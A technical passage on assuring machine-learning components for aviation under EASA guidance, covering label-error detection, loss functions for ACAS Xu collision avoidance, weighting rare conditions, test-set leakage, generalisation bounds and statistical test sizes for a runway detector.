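Rechecking 110,000 images by hand is impractical, so researchers use models to find suspicious labels. A typical method divides the data into five parts, trains a detector on four and applies it to the fifth, then repeats this until every image has a prediction from a detector that was not trained on it. A large network might otherwise memorise the wrong labels. The program then compares the predictions with the labels. A confident detection where there is no label suggests an omission, and a detection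 that only partly overlaps a label suggests a misaligned box. Loss inspection, one of the methods cited in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), flags labels with unusually high loss. A person then reviews the most suspicious cases.

Researchers often evaluate these methods on errors they have added themselves, because they then know where the errors are. Some methods also learn from such errors, as the title of *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) indicates. Penquitt and colleagues tested current methods on the real errors their relabelling had uncovered. Methods that did well on artificial errors struggled to find the real ones and to avoid false alarms. One plausible reason is that people mostly mislabel images that are also difficult for the model.

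A consistent labelling error can go undetected. If the labels place the corners 3 m too far left at every airport, a detector trained on them predicts the same positions, so its predictions don't conflict with the labels. LARD v2's five matching sources allow a partial check. Developers could train a detector on four sources and, for each runway, calculate the average sideways difference between its predictions and the labels in the fifth. This would reveal an offset that affected only the fifth source, but not one common to all five.

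Conversely, a correct label can look suspicious because the image is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and another 100 are correct but belong to steeply banked views, on which the detector does poorly. A search might flag 80 of the wrong labels, 40 of the steeply banked views and 49 of the 9,800 others. If the developers deleted all 169 images, they would remove most of the errors, but also 40% of the steeply banked views and only 0.5% of the ordinary ones. A detector trained on the remaining images would do even worse in steep banks, and the next search would flag more of those views.

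Automatically deleting flagged images would be worse in a test set, because it would remove images on which the detector fails and raise the score without improving the detector. Developers can avoid most of the damage by having a person mark the runway again in each flagged image, without seeing the old label or the prediction. The image then stays in the set with its corrected label.

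## Training the model and weighting rare conditions

EASA wants the applicant to document most of the training choices before training starts. Objective LM-02 of Issue 02 covers the model type, the learning algorithm, the loss function and its link to the performance metrics, the initial parameter values, and the performance expected on each data set. EASA also wants confirmation that the system can't keep learning in service, because it does not yet accept systems that do. Proposed Issue 03 renumbers these objectives (LM-10 becomes SU-LM-11, for example), as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

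### Preparing the inputs and choosing a model

Preprocessing converts raw inputs into numbers that suit the training procedure. For images, this usually means resizing them and scaling each pixel's brightness from 0–255 to 0–1. The aircraft's computer must apply exactly the same preprocessing in flight. If the training images stored colours in red-green-blue order and the camera delivers them in blue-green-red order, brown fields will reach the detector as blue.

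The way an input is encoded can make a task harder for a network to learn. Christensen and colleagues trained networks for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. HCAS receives the other aircraft's bearing as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, so bearings of −179 and 179 degrees are 358 apart in the input even though the actual directions differ by two degrees. The researchers suspect that this jump causes many of HCAS's errors. They suggest using the angle's sine and cosine instead, but have not tested the idea.

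The developer also has to choose the size of the model. A model that is too simple underfits, which means that it does poorly even on the training images. A model overfits when it learns details peculiar to those images, such as the car parks around one airport, and then does much worse at other airports. Objective LM-07-SL requires applicants to take this trade-off into account, in the statistical terms of bias and variance. For a squared error,

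expected error = bias² + variance + noise

where the average is over many models of the same type, each trained on different data. Bias is the distance between their average answer and the right one, variance measures how widely their answers scatter, and noise comes from the labels. Suppose the left edge of a runway is at pixel 506, and five training runs place it at 509, 510, 512, 514 and 515. The average is 512, so the bias is 6 pixels and the variance 5.2, and the squared error averages 36 + 5.2 = 41.2. A larger model would probably reduce the bias here, while more data would mainly reduce the scatter. EASA allows a simpler model with more bias if it still meets its targets, because it is easier to train and explain and may generalise better.

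### Losses that reflect the cost of an error

In collision avoidance, a missed alert can end in a collision, while a false alert costs an unnecessary turn. A developer can build this difference into the loss. Suppose a network estimates the probability p that an encounter needs a manoeuvre, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if not. The usual loss for such a task, cross-entropy, with an extra weight w on missed alerts, is

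ℓ = −w · y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

If a share q of similar-looking encounters need a manoeuvre, the average loss is lowest when

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 1, the network learns the true share. With w = 100 and a true share of 1%, it learns to output about 50%, so a system that alerts above 50% will alert when the real risk exceeds about 1%. But the output p is then no longer a probability, so any later function that treats it as one will overestimate the risk.

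ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, builds the trade-off between collisions and disruptive alerts into a table instead. Its designers calculate a score for each possible advisory in each encounter, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. With five scores for each of 120 million states, the table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the table in 2.4 MB (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

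Training data are almost unlimited, as they are for any network that copies a calculation. The designers got the 120 million states by thinning the full table by a factor of 180, and they could calculate a still finer table. Overfitting is also much less of a concern. Christensen and colleagues used every state in their tables for training, validation and testing, since the network only has to reproduce the tables. Those states all lie on the table's grid, and in flight their system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point.

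With an ordinary squared error, the network of Julian and colleagues estimated the scores accurately but often put them in the wrong order, because the best two advisories frequently have similar scores. They therefore increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory or overestimating any other. If e is the network's score minus the table's, the loss for each advisory is

- best advisory: 4c · e² if e < 0, otherwise e²
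- every other advisory: c · e² if e > 0, otherwise e²

The factor of four balances the best advisory against the four others. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn a value of 1.00 and "clear of conflict" 0.90. A network that predicts 0.94 and 0.96 misses the alert, while one that predicts 1.06 and 0.84 issues it. The two networks have the same ordinary squared error, but with c = 10, the one that misses the alert has 25 times the loss.

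The change raised the share of turning advisories that the network preserved from 72–74% to 90–94%. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) adds a term proportional to the error itself, which keeps the gradient strong when errors are small. But the asymmetric loss penalises a missed alert and a false alert equally if their score errors are the same, so only the table's scores reflect how their severity differs.

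The large network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones and simulated 10 million encounters:

| Version | Near collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67% | 2.7% |
| First small networks | 1,846 | 57% | 4.8% |
| After smoothing the scores | 1,564 | 61% | 4.4% |
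| After also correcting the targets | 1,451 | 65% | 3.1% |

The first small networks alerted less often than the table and had 25% more near collisions, which suggests that they missed alerts. One cause was a penalty that abruptly lowered some "clear of conflict" scores. Networks represent such jumps poorly, so the researchers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the outputs instead. The loss function also widened the gap between the best advisory and the next, so the adjustments that the system makes to the scores during use no longer changed the network's choice as intended. The researchers fixed this by including those adjustments when they determined which advisory was best. The final networks had slightly fewer near collisions than the table, but the difference was only 21 and might be due to chance.

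Overall accuracy can hide errors in rare states. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked five of the 45 widely used ACAS Xu networks against the lookup tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states that were clear of conflict but in only 57–70% of those that needed a manoeuvre. If 90% of states were clear, a network with 98% agreement there and 60% elsewhere would score 94% overall. Some of the errors in states that needed a manoeuvre are milder than a missed alert, such as a weak turn in place of a strong one.

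Boniol and colleagues also question whether this task needs learning. They stored the best advisory for every state in decision diagrams, which merge repeated patterns without error. This shrank the five tables from 944 MB each to about 12 MB in total, well below the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered acceptable. However, the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to combine its advice when several aircraft are nearby. Christensen and colleagues also gave up the scores when they trained networks on the best advisory alone. For smaller networks, this cut the typical share of states given the wrong advisory at least tenfold.

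### Weighting rare images

A runway detector's data may not match operations. Suppose 1% of 10,000 training images show night approaches, but 10% of operations take place at night. The developer can correct the proportions by giving each image a weight wᵢ, equal to the operational share of its condition divided by its share of the data:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each night image gets a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10 and each day image 0.90/0.99 = 0.91. The weighted loss now estimates the average loss in operation, but less precisely than 10,000 images in the right proportions would. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

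n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 10,000² / (100 · 10² + 9,900 · 0.91²) ≈ 5,500

This figure overstates how much the data contain about night approaches, because there are only 100 night images, perhaps from a handful of airports. It is also accurate only if errors vary equally by day and by night. If the detector missed 5% of runways at night and 1% by day in a test set with the same make-up, the weighted miss rate would be only as precise as one from about 2,500 images drawn at random from operations. With five misses among the 100 night runways, the true night miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, whatever the weights.

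Weighting can also make training erratic. In random batches of 64 images, about half the batches contain no night image, and in the others a single night image can count as much as 11 day images. Drawing night images more often has the same average effect but makes the training updates steadier, and the developer can vary the colours or blur each time an image is drawn. Either way, the network trains on the same 100 scenes repeatedly and may memorise them. If it is large enough to fit every training image almost perfectly, all the losses approach zero and the weights make little difference.

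A developer may weight night images above their operational share in training if a miss at night is more dangerous, but should still use the operational weights to estimate the error in service.

### Training just beyond the ODD

LARD v2 also tests whether training data should include examples just outside the ODD. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD must draw a box around a runway 2.9 degrees off the centreline but not around an almost identical one at 3.1 degrees. Bougacha and colleagues suspected that this would harm training. They tested this with the two detectors whose ranking depended on the labelling rules. Both were YOLOv8 models with the same settings, but only the second was also trained on runways in the Extended ODD. The scores below are lower than those given earlier because they average over stricter overlap thresholds as well as 50%.

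| Measure | Trained inside the ODD | Trained inside and just beyond |
|---|---|---|
| mAP, runways inside the ODD as targets | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| mAP, both groups as targets | 0.650 | 0.694 |
| Extended mAP | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| Extended ODD runways found, of 8,178 | 4,632 | 7,808 |

As before, the second detector loses points in the first row for finding runways just outside the ODD. The researchers therefore defined an extended mAP. With I as the set of runways inside the ODD, J as any selection of those just outside and P as the detector's boxes,

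e-mAP = max over J of mAP(targets I and J, boxes P)

In extended mAP, the targets depend on which runways the detector finds. Suppose an image shows one runway inside the ODD and two just outside, and the detector finds the first and one of the others. Ordinary mAP counts a false detection if only the inside runway is a target, and a miss if all three are. Extended mAP can use just the two detected runways as targets, which gives a perfect score. A detector that found only the inside runway would also get a perfect score.

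Making this choice after the test is reasonable for comparing detectors that behave differently near the boundary, but the resulting score is a poor basis for approval. Misses in the band go unpenalized, and the two detectors have different numbers of targets, 58,242 and 61,418. A developer could instead decide before the test that boxes on Extended ODD runways count neither for nor against a detector.

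The published figures also conflict with the definition. J may be empty, so extended mAP cannot be lower than mAP for runways inside the ODD, but the first detector has an extended mAP of 0.688 and an mAP of 0.697 inside the ODD. The program probably added every Extended ODD runway that the detector had found, without searching for the best selection. Under the stated definition, the first detector would score at least 0.697, almost the same as the other's 0.698. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the extra examples help just beyond the boundary, but weak evidence of any effect inside it. Bougacha and colleagues also report no repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to random variation between runs.

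A detector can have a high mAP and still return many false boxes. The detector trained on both groups returned 100,504 boxes, at least 39,000 of which matched no target even under the extended rule. The other detector returned at least 21,000 such unmatched boxes. Most of the unmatched boxes probably either had low confidence scores, and so had little effect on mAP, or marked runways even farther outside the ODD. Before deployment, the developer has to choose a confidence threshold and count the false boxes above it.

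### When to stop

The training program calculates the loss on the training and validation sets after each epoch, one pass through all the training data. Both losses usually fall at first. If the validation loss then rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model has begun to overfit. The developer stops training after a set number of epochs without improvement and keeps the parameters from the epoch with the best validation result. Under objective LM-05, the applicant must keep the training curves as part of the record.

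The best point to stop training depends on the mix of validation images. Suppose further training lowers the daytime miss rate from 1.2% to 1.0% but raises the night-time rate from 5% to 8%. On a validation set with 1% night images, the overall rate improves from 1.24% to 1.07%. With 10% night images, the share in operation, it worsens from 1.58% to 1.70%. The developer should therefore weight the validation score too, and plot a separate curve for each important condition.

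Training on collision-avoidance tables involves no held-out set. Julian and colleagues trained their large network for 1,200 epochs, or about 2.2 million steps, which took four days. Christensen and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 epochs and stopped after 1,000 epochs without improvement, solely to save computing time.

### Repeating the run

Training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. LM-07-SL requires evidence that the training process is reproducible. EASA lists labelling errors, random starting values, replaced data points and added noise among the sources of instability to analyse under LM-11. Using the same random numbers each time can make a run repeatable, but doesn't show that different starting values would have worked as well.

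A developer might train the runway detector ten times with different random starts, then ten more times with a different tenth of the training airports left out each time. Leaving out whole airports is a harder test than leaving out random images, which would keep other views of the same runways in the training set. The developer should also compare the runs image by image. If two detectors that differ only in their random start each miss 2% of runways, but not the same 2%, the random start determines which runways the detector misses.

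Larger models can make training results less predictable. Christensen and colleagues trained each configuration five times and found that going beyond 50 to 100 nodes per layer hardly improved the median result but substantially increased the spread between runs. For their final system, they kept the best of the five runs for each network, which was safe because they had checked every state in the table. A runway detector can't be checked exhaustively, and the best of five equally good runs would score on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean by luck alone.

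For Objective LM-08, EASA suggests calculating bias and variance as the mean and variance of the selected model's training errors. These figures describe how one model's errors vary between images, not how models vary between training runs, so an applicant could meet the objective with a model that the next training run would not reproduce.

### Freezing and compressing the model

After training, the developer freezes the model by turning its weights into constants and removing anything used only in training, such as the gradients. The developer then usually has to convert the model to another format to run on the aircraft's computer, and often has to make it smaller. Pruning does this by removing connections, and quantisation by storing each weight with fewer bits. With 8 bits, for example, the possible values for weights between −1 and 1 are about 0.008 apart.

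Julian and colleagues pruned their large network by removing the 2% of connections with the smallest weights, retraining, and repeating. After they had removed 60% of the connections, the share of wrong advisories had doubled from about 2% to about 4%, and the changes were scattered across the whole range of encounters. A developer therefore can't retest only the conditions where the advisories seem most likely to have changed.

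EASA requires applicants to assess any optimisation that may affect behaviour (LM-06) and to validate every conversion after training (IMP-04). It lists the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point, among the later steps that should leave behaviour unchanged. But rounding nearly always changes the outputs slightly, so the applicant has to set a tolerance in advance. For a runway detector, the requirement might be that no box edge moves by more than half a pixel and no confidence score by more than 0.01. Even a change within that tolerance can push a score below the detection threshold, so the developer should run the original and converted models on the same images and examine every runway that only one detects.

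## What an independent test set can prove

After training, the developer scores the frozen model on the test set. Objective DM-06 of Issue 02 requires the applicant to divide the data into separate training, validation and test sets that meet the DQRs on independence. EASA wants the applicant to use the test set twice, on the trained model and on the converted version that runs on the aircraft's computer. The score is only useful if the test images are new to the model, which is harder to ensure than it may seem.

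### How test images leak into training

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during development, so that it scores better on them than it would on new ones. With flight video, the usual cause is splitting the frames at random. At 140 knots and ten frames a second, an aircraft moves about 7 m between frames, so neighbouring images are almost identical. If a random 80% of frames go into the training set and the rest into the test set, 96% of the test frames will have at least one adjacent frame in the training set. A program that stored the training images and returned the label of the most similar one would do well on this test but fail at every new airport.

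EASA's rule against shared data points (DM-07-5) does not exclude such a split, because two neighbouring frames are different data points. The applicant should therefore write a stricter rule into the DQRs, under which all images that share something the model could recognise go into the same set:

| Keep together | What the model could otherwise recognise | What the test then measures |
|---|---|---|
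| All frames from a flight | The light, the clouds, the traffic on the ground | Performance on another flight |
| All flights to an airport | The terminal, roads and coastline around the runway | Performance at a new airport |
| All flights by an aircraft | The camera's position and vibration | Performance on another aircraft of the same type |
| All images from a sensor | A scratch on the lens, the colour balance | Performance with a replacement camera |
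| All flights in a season | Snow, crops, the length of shadows | Performance at another time of year |

How to split the data between training and testing depends on what the applicant wants to claim. If the detector will only serve a fixed list of airports, the developer can train and test at those airports, as long as the flights and seasons differ. If it must work anywhere, the test airports must not appear in the training data, which is why Bougacha and colleagues split LARD v2 by airport. Their split also keeps the five renderings of each view together. They leave users to take validation images from the training half, which should also be divided by airport. Otherwise the validation loss may keep falling while the detector memorises the airports, and training will stop too late.

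Splitting by several groups at once uses up data quickly. Suppose four aircraft visit every airport equally often, and the developer reserves one aircraft and a fifth of the airports for testing. Only 5% of the flights combine the reserved aircraft with a reserved airport, and 60% involve neither. The remaining 35% can't be used for training, but they help diagnose failures. If the detector does well at the reserved airports with familiar aircraft and badly at familiar airports with the reserved aircraft, the camera installation is the likely cause.

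Test data can also leak into training in less obvious ways. If the developer makes altered copies of images before splitting the data, copies of the same image may end up in both the training and test sets. Average brightness and other figures used to scale the inputs should come from the training images alone. A supplier's pretrained network may have been trained on images of the test airports. For purchased models, EASA drops DM-06 because the applicant has to provide only a test set. It keeps DM-07, but the applicant can hardly check that the test set is independent without the supplier's training records.

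### How repeated corrections use up a test set

A clean test set loses its value when developers use its results to improve the model. Suppose a detector fails in 1,000 different situations, each of which makes up one in 100,000 operational images, so its true error rate is 1%. A test on 10,000 images will produce about 100 failures, from about 95 of the situations. The developers collect more training images of those 95 situations and fix all the failures. The error rate on the same test set is now zero, but the true error rate has fallen only to about 0.9%, because the other 905 situations never appeared in the test.

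Choosing between versions has a milder effect. If 20 versions all have a true error rate of 1% but miss different images, the best will typically show an error rate of about 0.8% on 10,000 images by luck.

This is why EASA warns that corrections prompted by a test may invalidate the test set. EASA doesn't specify how much use is too much. A cautious applicant would prepare several test sets in advance, have people outside the development team keep them, and use a new one after each correction prompted by a test result. The developers can then add the old set to the training or validation data.

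### What a generalisation bound promises

A test score is an estimate, and EASA also wants a limit on how wrong the estimate could be. Objective LM-04 requires the applicant to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". In symbols, the generalisation gap is

G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the model's average error on its training data and E_out its expected error in operation. A generalisation bound then has the form

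P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, for example, the gap stays below two percentage points with a probability of more than 95%. This probability reflects the randomness in collecting the data. If the developer collected many new training sets of the same size and retrained on each, the gap would stay below two points in more than 95% of cases. Nobody can know whether the actual data set is one of the exceptions.

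The gap between training error and operational error can be small even when both errors are large. For example, a detector that misses 20% of runways in training and 21% in operation has a gap of only one percentage point. The applicant therefore needs both a low measured error and a tight bound on the gap.

Objective LM-14 then requires the applicant to check the bound using the test set. If the bound allows the test error to be at most two points above the training error, and it is five points above, something is wrong. For example, the test set may come from different conditions than the training data. A result within the bound is weaker evidence, because almost any result will fall within a very loose bound.

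### Why bounds from training data are too loose

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well models generalise, can provide a bound before any testing. EASA gives an example that goes back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971:

G < √( (d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which models in the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, straight lines that divide points on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three points in every possible way if they form a triangle, but no arrangement of four points allows this.

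For large neural networks, the dimension can run into the millions. With d = 1,000,000, n = 10 million and 95% confidence, the formula gives

√( (1,000,000 · log 20 + log 20) / 10,000,000 ) ≈ 0.55

A detector with a 1% error rate in training could therefore have an error rate of up to 56% in operation, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Accepting a lower confidence would not help, because the confidence term adds only 3 to a total of about 3 million. More data would help, but a bound of one percentage point would take about 124 billion examples. A single computer would need nearly 8,000 years to render that many images at two seconds each, the fastest rendering rate for LARD v2. LARD v2 has fewer images than the assumed dimension, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

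The constants vary between versions of the formula. A common version adds 1 to the logarithm and gives 0.63 for the same figures. Another also multiplies everything under the root by 8 and gives about 1.8, which sets no useful limit because an error rate can't exceed 1. An applicant who relies on such a bound should state which theorem it comes from.

These bounds are loose because they must hold for every model in the family, including those that memorise their training images, and for every possible distribution of images. Trained networks usually generalise far better than the bounds guarantee, but the formula leaves out the factors that make them do so.

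EASA and Daedalean examined this problem in their first joint study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). The study used a specific application to investigate how developers could provide assurance for neural networks, and EASA regards it as the first major step towards learning assurance. The W-shaped process also comes from this study, as EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) recounts. The study's results on generalisation were discouraging. EASA draws on them in Issue 02 to conclude that generalisation bounds for large models are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA does not rule out that applicants will be able to use sharper bounds in the foreseeable future.

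One way to sharpen them is to compress the model. If the developer can write down the final network in B bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, there are at most 2^B possible networks, and the gap is at most

√( (B · log 2 + log(2/δ)) / 2n )

A network with 600,000 weights of 8 bits each takes up 4.8 million bits, and with 10 million examples its bound is 0.41. Compressing the network to a tenth of that size would lower the bound to 0.13, which is still far too high to be useful for a flight function. The new bound would also cover only the compressed network, which may have a higher training error.

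Another approach, PAC-Bayes, depends on how plausible the trained model was before training. *Generalization bounds* (2020) presents a version based on the marginal likelihood, which is roughly the probability that a randomly drawn, untrained network would already fit the training labels. In extensive experiments, this version performed significantly better than PAC-Bayes bounds calculated from the network's parameters. It met four of the paper's seven criteria for a good bound, and results on two more were promising but not fully conclusive. It is a candidate for further research, but not yet a convincing basis for an approval.

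In its 2024 report, the MLEAP Consortium updated the classification of bounds from the first EASA-Daedalean study and analysed the limitations of existing methods for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. It also listed common mistakes in developing machine-learning models, such as inappropriate data splits and evaluation metrics, and warned that people misunderstand some of the bounds. Some measures calculated from the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who picked the network with the better value would tend to get the one that generalises worse.

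One reason for caution with such measures is that they can change while the detector's behaviour stays the same. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Two weights of 1, one in each layer, become 10 and 0.1, and the sum of their squares rises from 2 to about 100.

### Bounds from the test data alone

EASA's alternative is to derive the bound from the test results. If the developer fixes the model before the test and each of n independent cases counts as either right or wrong, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between the measured and the true error rate to

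√( log(2/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this is about 1.4 percentage points. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so it holds equally for a tiny network and an enormous one. EASA names the drawback, which is that the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training set.

The formula applies only to scores that are averages over cases, such as the share of runways missed. It doesn't apply directly to mAP, which depends on how the confidence scores of boxes from all the images rank against one another. A developer who trains and compares detectors by mAP should therefore set a separate pass-or-fail criterion for the final test.

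The calculation also shows how much reusing a test set widens the margin. If developers test K versions on the same set, 2/δ becomes 2K/δ, and for 20 versions the margin grows from 1.4 to 1.8 points. This modest increase applies only if the results did not guide the development of later versions. Developers can come close to meeting this condition if the keepers of the test set report only "pass" or "fail" and testing stops at the first pass. Every earlier result was then a "fail", which told the developers only that they had to continue. If they look at the images the detector missed, the calculation no longer holds for later versions.

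A margin of 1.4 points is good enough for some functions. A measured accuracy of 97% on 10,000 independent photographs would be convincing evidence of meeting the MLEAP Consortium's 95% target for damage detection, if the labels were accurate enough. When errors are rare, an exact calculation gives a narrower range than Hoeffding's inequality. With 100 errors in 10,000 cases, the true error rate probably lies between 0.8% and 1.2%.

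Demonstrating a very low error rate takes far more cases. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, the developer needs about 300,000 independent cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 474,000, and if two occur, to about 630,000.

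The developer has to choose the permitted number of failures before the test. Suppose the developer plans to test 300,000 cases and to continue to 474,000 if exactly one fails. A detector that only just misses the requirement then has about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Even a detector twice as good as required, which fails once in 200,000 cases, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a failure. The detector therefore has to be much better than the requirement for the test to be worth starting, and targets for whole aircraft systems can be stricter still.

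### Counting approaches and airports instead of frames

A two-minute approach recorded at ten frames a second yields 1,200 images, so 250 approaches are enough to collect 300,000. But if glare hides the threshold markings in one frame, it almost certainly hides them in the next, so the images amount to at most 250 independent cases. If the detector worked on all 250 approaches, it could still fail on about 1.2% of approaches in general.

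Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. For n images in groups of m,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the images always fail together. With 1,200 images per approach and a correlation of only 0.1, an approach is worth about ten independent images. The developer could estimate ρ from the test results, but not if there are no failures to analyse. Counting whole approaches is safer.

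Flying 300,000 approaches is harder than collecting 300,000 images. Fifty airliners with cameras, each flying four approaches a day, would take about four years. The approaches would not be fully independent, because many would end at the same airports. A detector that confuses a taxiway with the runway at one airport may do so on every approach there.

For a claim about new airports, the airport is therefore the unit to count. The table shows the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test in which nothing failed:

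| Independent cases without failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

LARD v2 reserves about 130 airports for testing. Runways inside the ODD appear 53,610 times in the images on which Bougacha and colleagues scored their first two detectors. If each appearance were an independent case, a perfect result would limit the failure rate to about 0.006%. If each airport counts as one case instead, the same result would still allow the detector to fail at up to 2.3% of airports, a limit about 400 times higher. Splitting the airports across three separate rounds of testing would leave about 43 per round and raise the limit to 6.7%. To get below 1%, a developer would need 299 test airports, more than LARD v2 contains in total. The real approach images that Fritsch and colleagues used for testing come from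 only ten airports, so even a perfect score on all 683 images would allow the detector to fail at up to 26% of airports.

These figures are upper limits, and the true rates may be much lower. An applicant can also narrow the claim by seeking approval only for a published list of runways. If the developer tests the detector at every one, there is no uncertainty about unseen airports, and the remaining uncertainty is how its performance varies between approaches. This would suit an airline with 40 destinations better than a manufacturer of general aviation aircraft, whose customers may land almost anywhere.

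### When operation differs from the test

All of these bounds assume that the cases in operation come from the same distribution as those in the data. EASA therefore treats assessing the data's completeness and representativeness as a prerequisite for deriving generalisation bounds. A bound calculated from X-Plane images can be mathematically correct but useless for a real camera. The detector trained on X-Plane alone could have had a tight bound despite its poor results on other sources.

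Rare conditions need their own test cases. Suppose one approach in 1,000 involves a steep bank far from the runway. A random sample of 30,000 approaches would contain about 30 of these. If the developer instead tests 30,000 ordinary approaches and 300 with steep banks, and the detector never fails, the upper limits on its failure rate are 0.01% for ordinary approaches and 1% for steep banks. Weighted by how often each occurs, the overall limit is about 0.011%. The extra 300 approaches hardly change that figure, but they lower the limit for steep banks from about 10% to 1%. Both limits hold with at least 90% confidence, since each has a 5% chance of being wrong.

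A test set can only be designed to cover conditions that someone has identified. Suppose a detector completes 300,000 independent approaches without a failure, which supports a claim that it fails in at most one approach in 100,000. In service, however, one approach in 1,000 involves a kind of haze that was missing from the test. If the detector always fails in that haze, its failure rate in service will be at least about one in 1,000, a hundred times the claimed limit. To support the original claim, the applicant would have to show either that conditions missing from the test make up less than about one in 100,000 approaches, or that the detector works in those conditions. Testing more approaches of the same kind would not show either.

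## Searching for conditions in which the model fails

A detector can pass an independent test and still fail nearly every time in a condition that makes up a small part of the data. EASA names the absence of "unintended behaviour" as one of the main challenges behind Issue 02. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) looks for such behaviour between the training examples, in slightly disturbed versions of an example, and near the boundary of the ODD. Because these searches lead to corrections, developers should not use the final test set in them.

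### Results by condition

The simplest search is to sort the test cases by condition and score each group. Suppose a detector meant for day and night finds 99% of runways:

| Condition | Runways | Missed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,800 | 60 | 99.4% |
| Night | 200 | 40 | 80% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

Night cases make up 2% of the data but 40% of the misses. The MLEAP Consortium raises the same issue about its 95% accuracy target, whose meaning depends on how errors are distributed among the other 5% of cases.

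The developer should set a minimum level of performance for each condition before the test. If the detector must find at least 95% of runways at night, a test of 200 independent cases shows this with 95% confidence only if the detector misses four or fewer. With fewer than 59 cases, even a perfect result isn't enough. Scoring many groups also produces false alarms. If each of 40 groups has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, about two will look bad on average, so the developer needs new cases to confirm a suspicious result.

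This method can't reveal failures linked to a condition that nobody recorded. If the records don't include whether the runway was wet, any failures on wet runways are scattered among the other groups. Scoring one condition at a time can also miss a failure that happens only when two conditions occur together, such as a wet runway at night, unless the developer also scores that combination.

### Withholding a condition from training

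A developer can simulate a condition that nobody thought to collect examples of by removing every example of a known condition from the training data, training a new detector and testing it on the removed examples. LARD v2 includes a test of this kind, with one image source left out of training.

Removing images also shrinks the training set, so the comparison needs a control detector trained with the same number of images removed at random. Suppose a detector trained on all the images finds 98% of waterside runways at airports it has never seen. A detector trained without any waterside airports finds 91%, and the control finds 97%. About six of the seven percentage points lost are then due to the absence of waterside airports from training.

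The detector fails the test if withholding a condition from training, such as waterside airports, lowers its performance in that condition by more than a limit set in advance. This doesn't disqualify the final detector, which does train on waterside airports, but it suggests that the detector may perform poorly in conditions absent from all the data. If the developer withholds ten conditions in turn, the largest drop is more useful than the average, because nobody knows which of them an unexpected condition will resemble. The developer has to remove each condition thoroughly, since withholding fog but keeping haze makes the test too easy. A pretrained network may also have seen the condition already. Even a good result is limited evidence, because an unexpected condition may differ more from the training data than any the developer thought to withhold.

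### Fog, glare, blur and sensor noise

Developers can also degrade images they already have. In uniform fog, a pixel of original brightness I becomes

I_fog = I · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−3d / V)

where d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, V the visibility and A the brightness of the fog. With a visibility of 5,000 m, a runway keeps 85% of its contrast at 280 m and 55% at 1,000 m, but less than 3% at 6,000 m. A tempting shortcut is to blend the whole image evenly with grey. That fades the nearby ground as much as the distant runway, so it is a poor imitation of fog.

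Blur depends on how far the camera turns while the shutter is open. If vibration turns a LARD v2 camera at 10 degrees per second during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, the image smears by about three pixels. The smear is nearly half the width of a 45 m runway seen from 6,000 m, but only 2% of its width from 280 m. To simulate sensor noise, a program adds a random number to each pixel. To simulate glare, it sets a patch of the image to full brightness, which erases whatever was there.

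In each case the developer raises the severity in steps until the detector no longer meets its requirement. If this happens inside the ODD, the detector has failed, so the severity scale has to use the ODD's own units, such as metres of visibility. A setting like "level 3" in a software package can't be compared with an operating limit. How quickly performance drops beyond the limit also matters. A detector that finds 97% of runways at the 5,000 m limit and 40% at 4,500 m has passed, but a small error in the reported visibility could lead to its use in conditions where it misses most runways.

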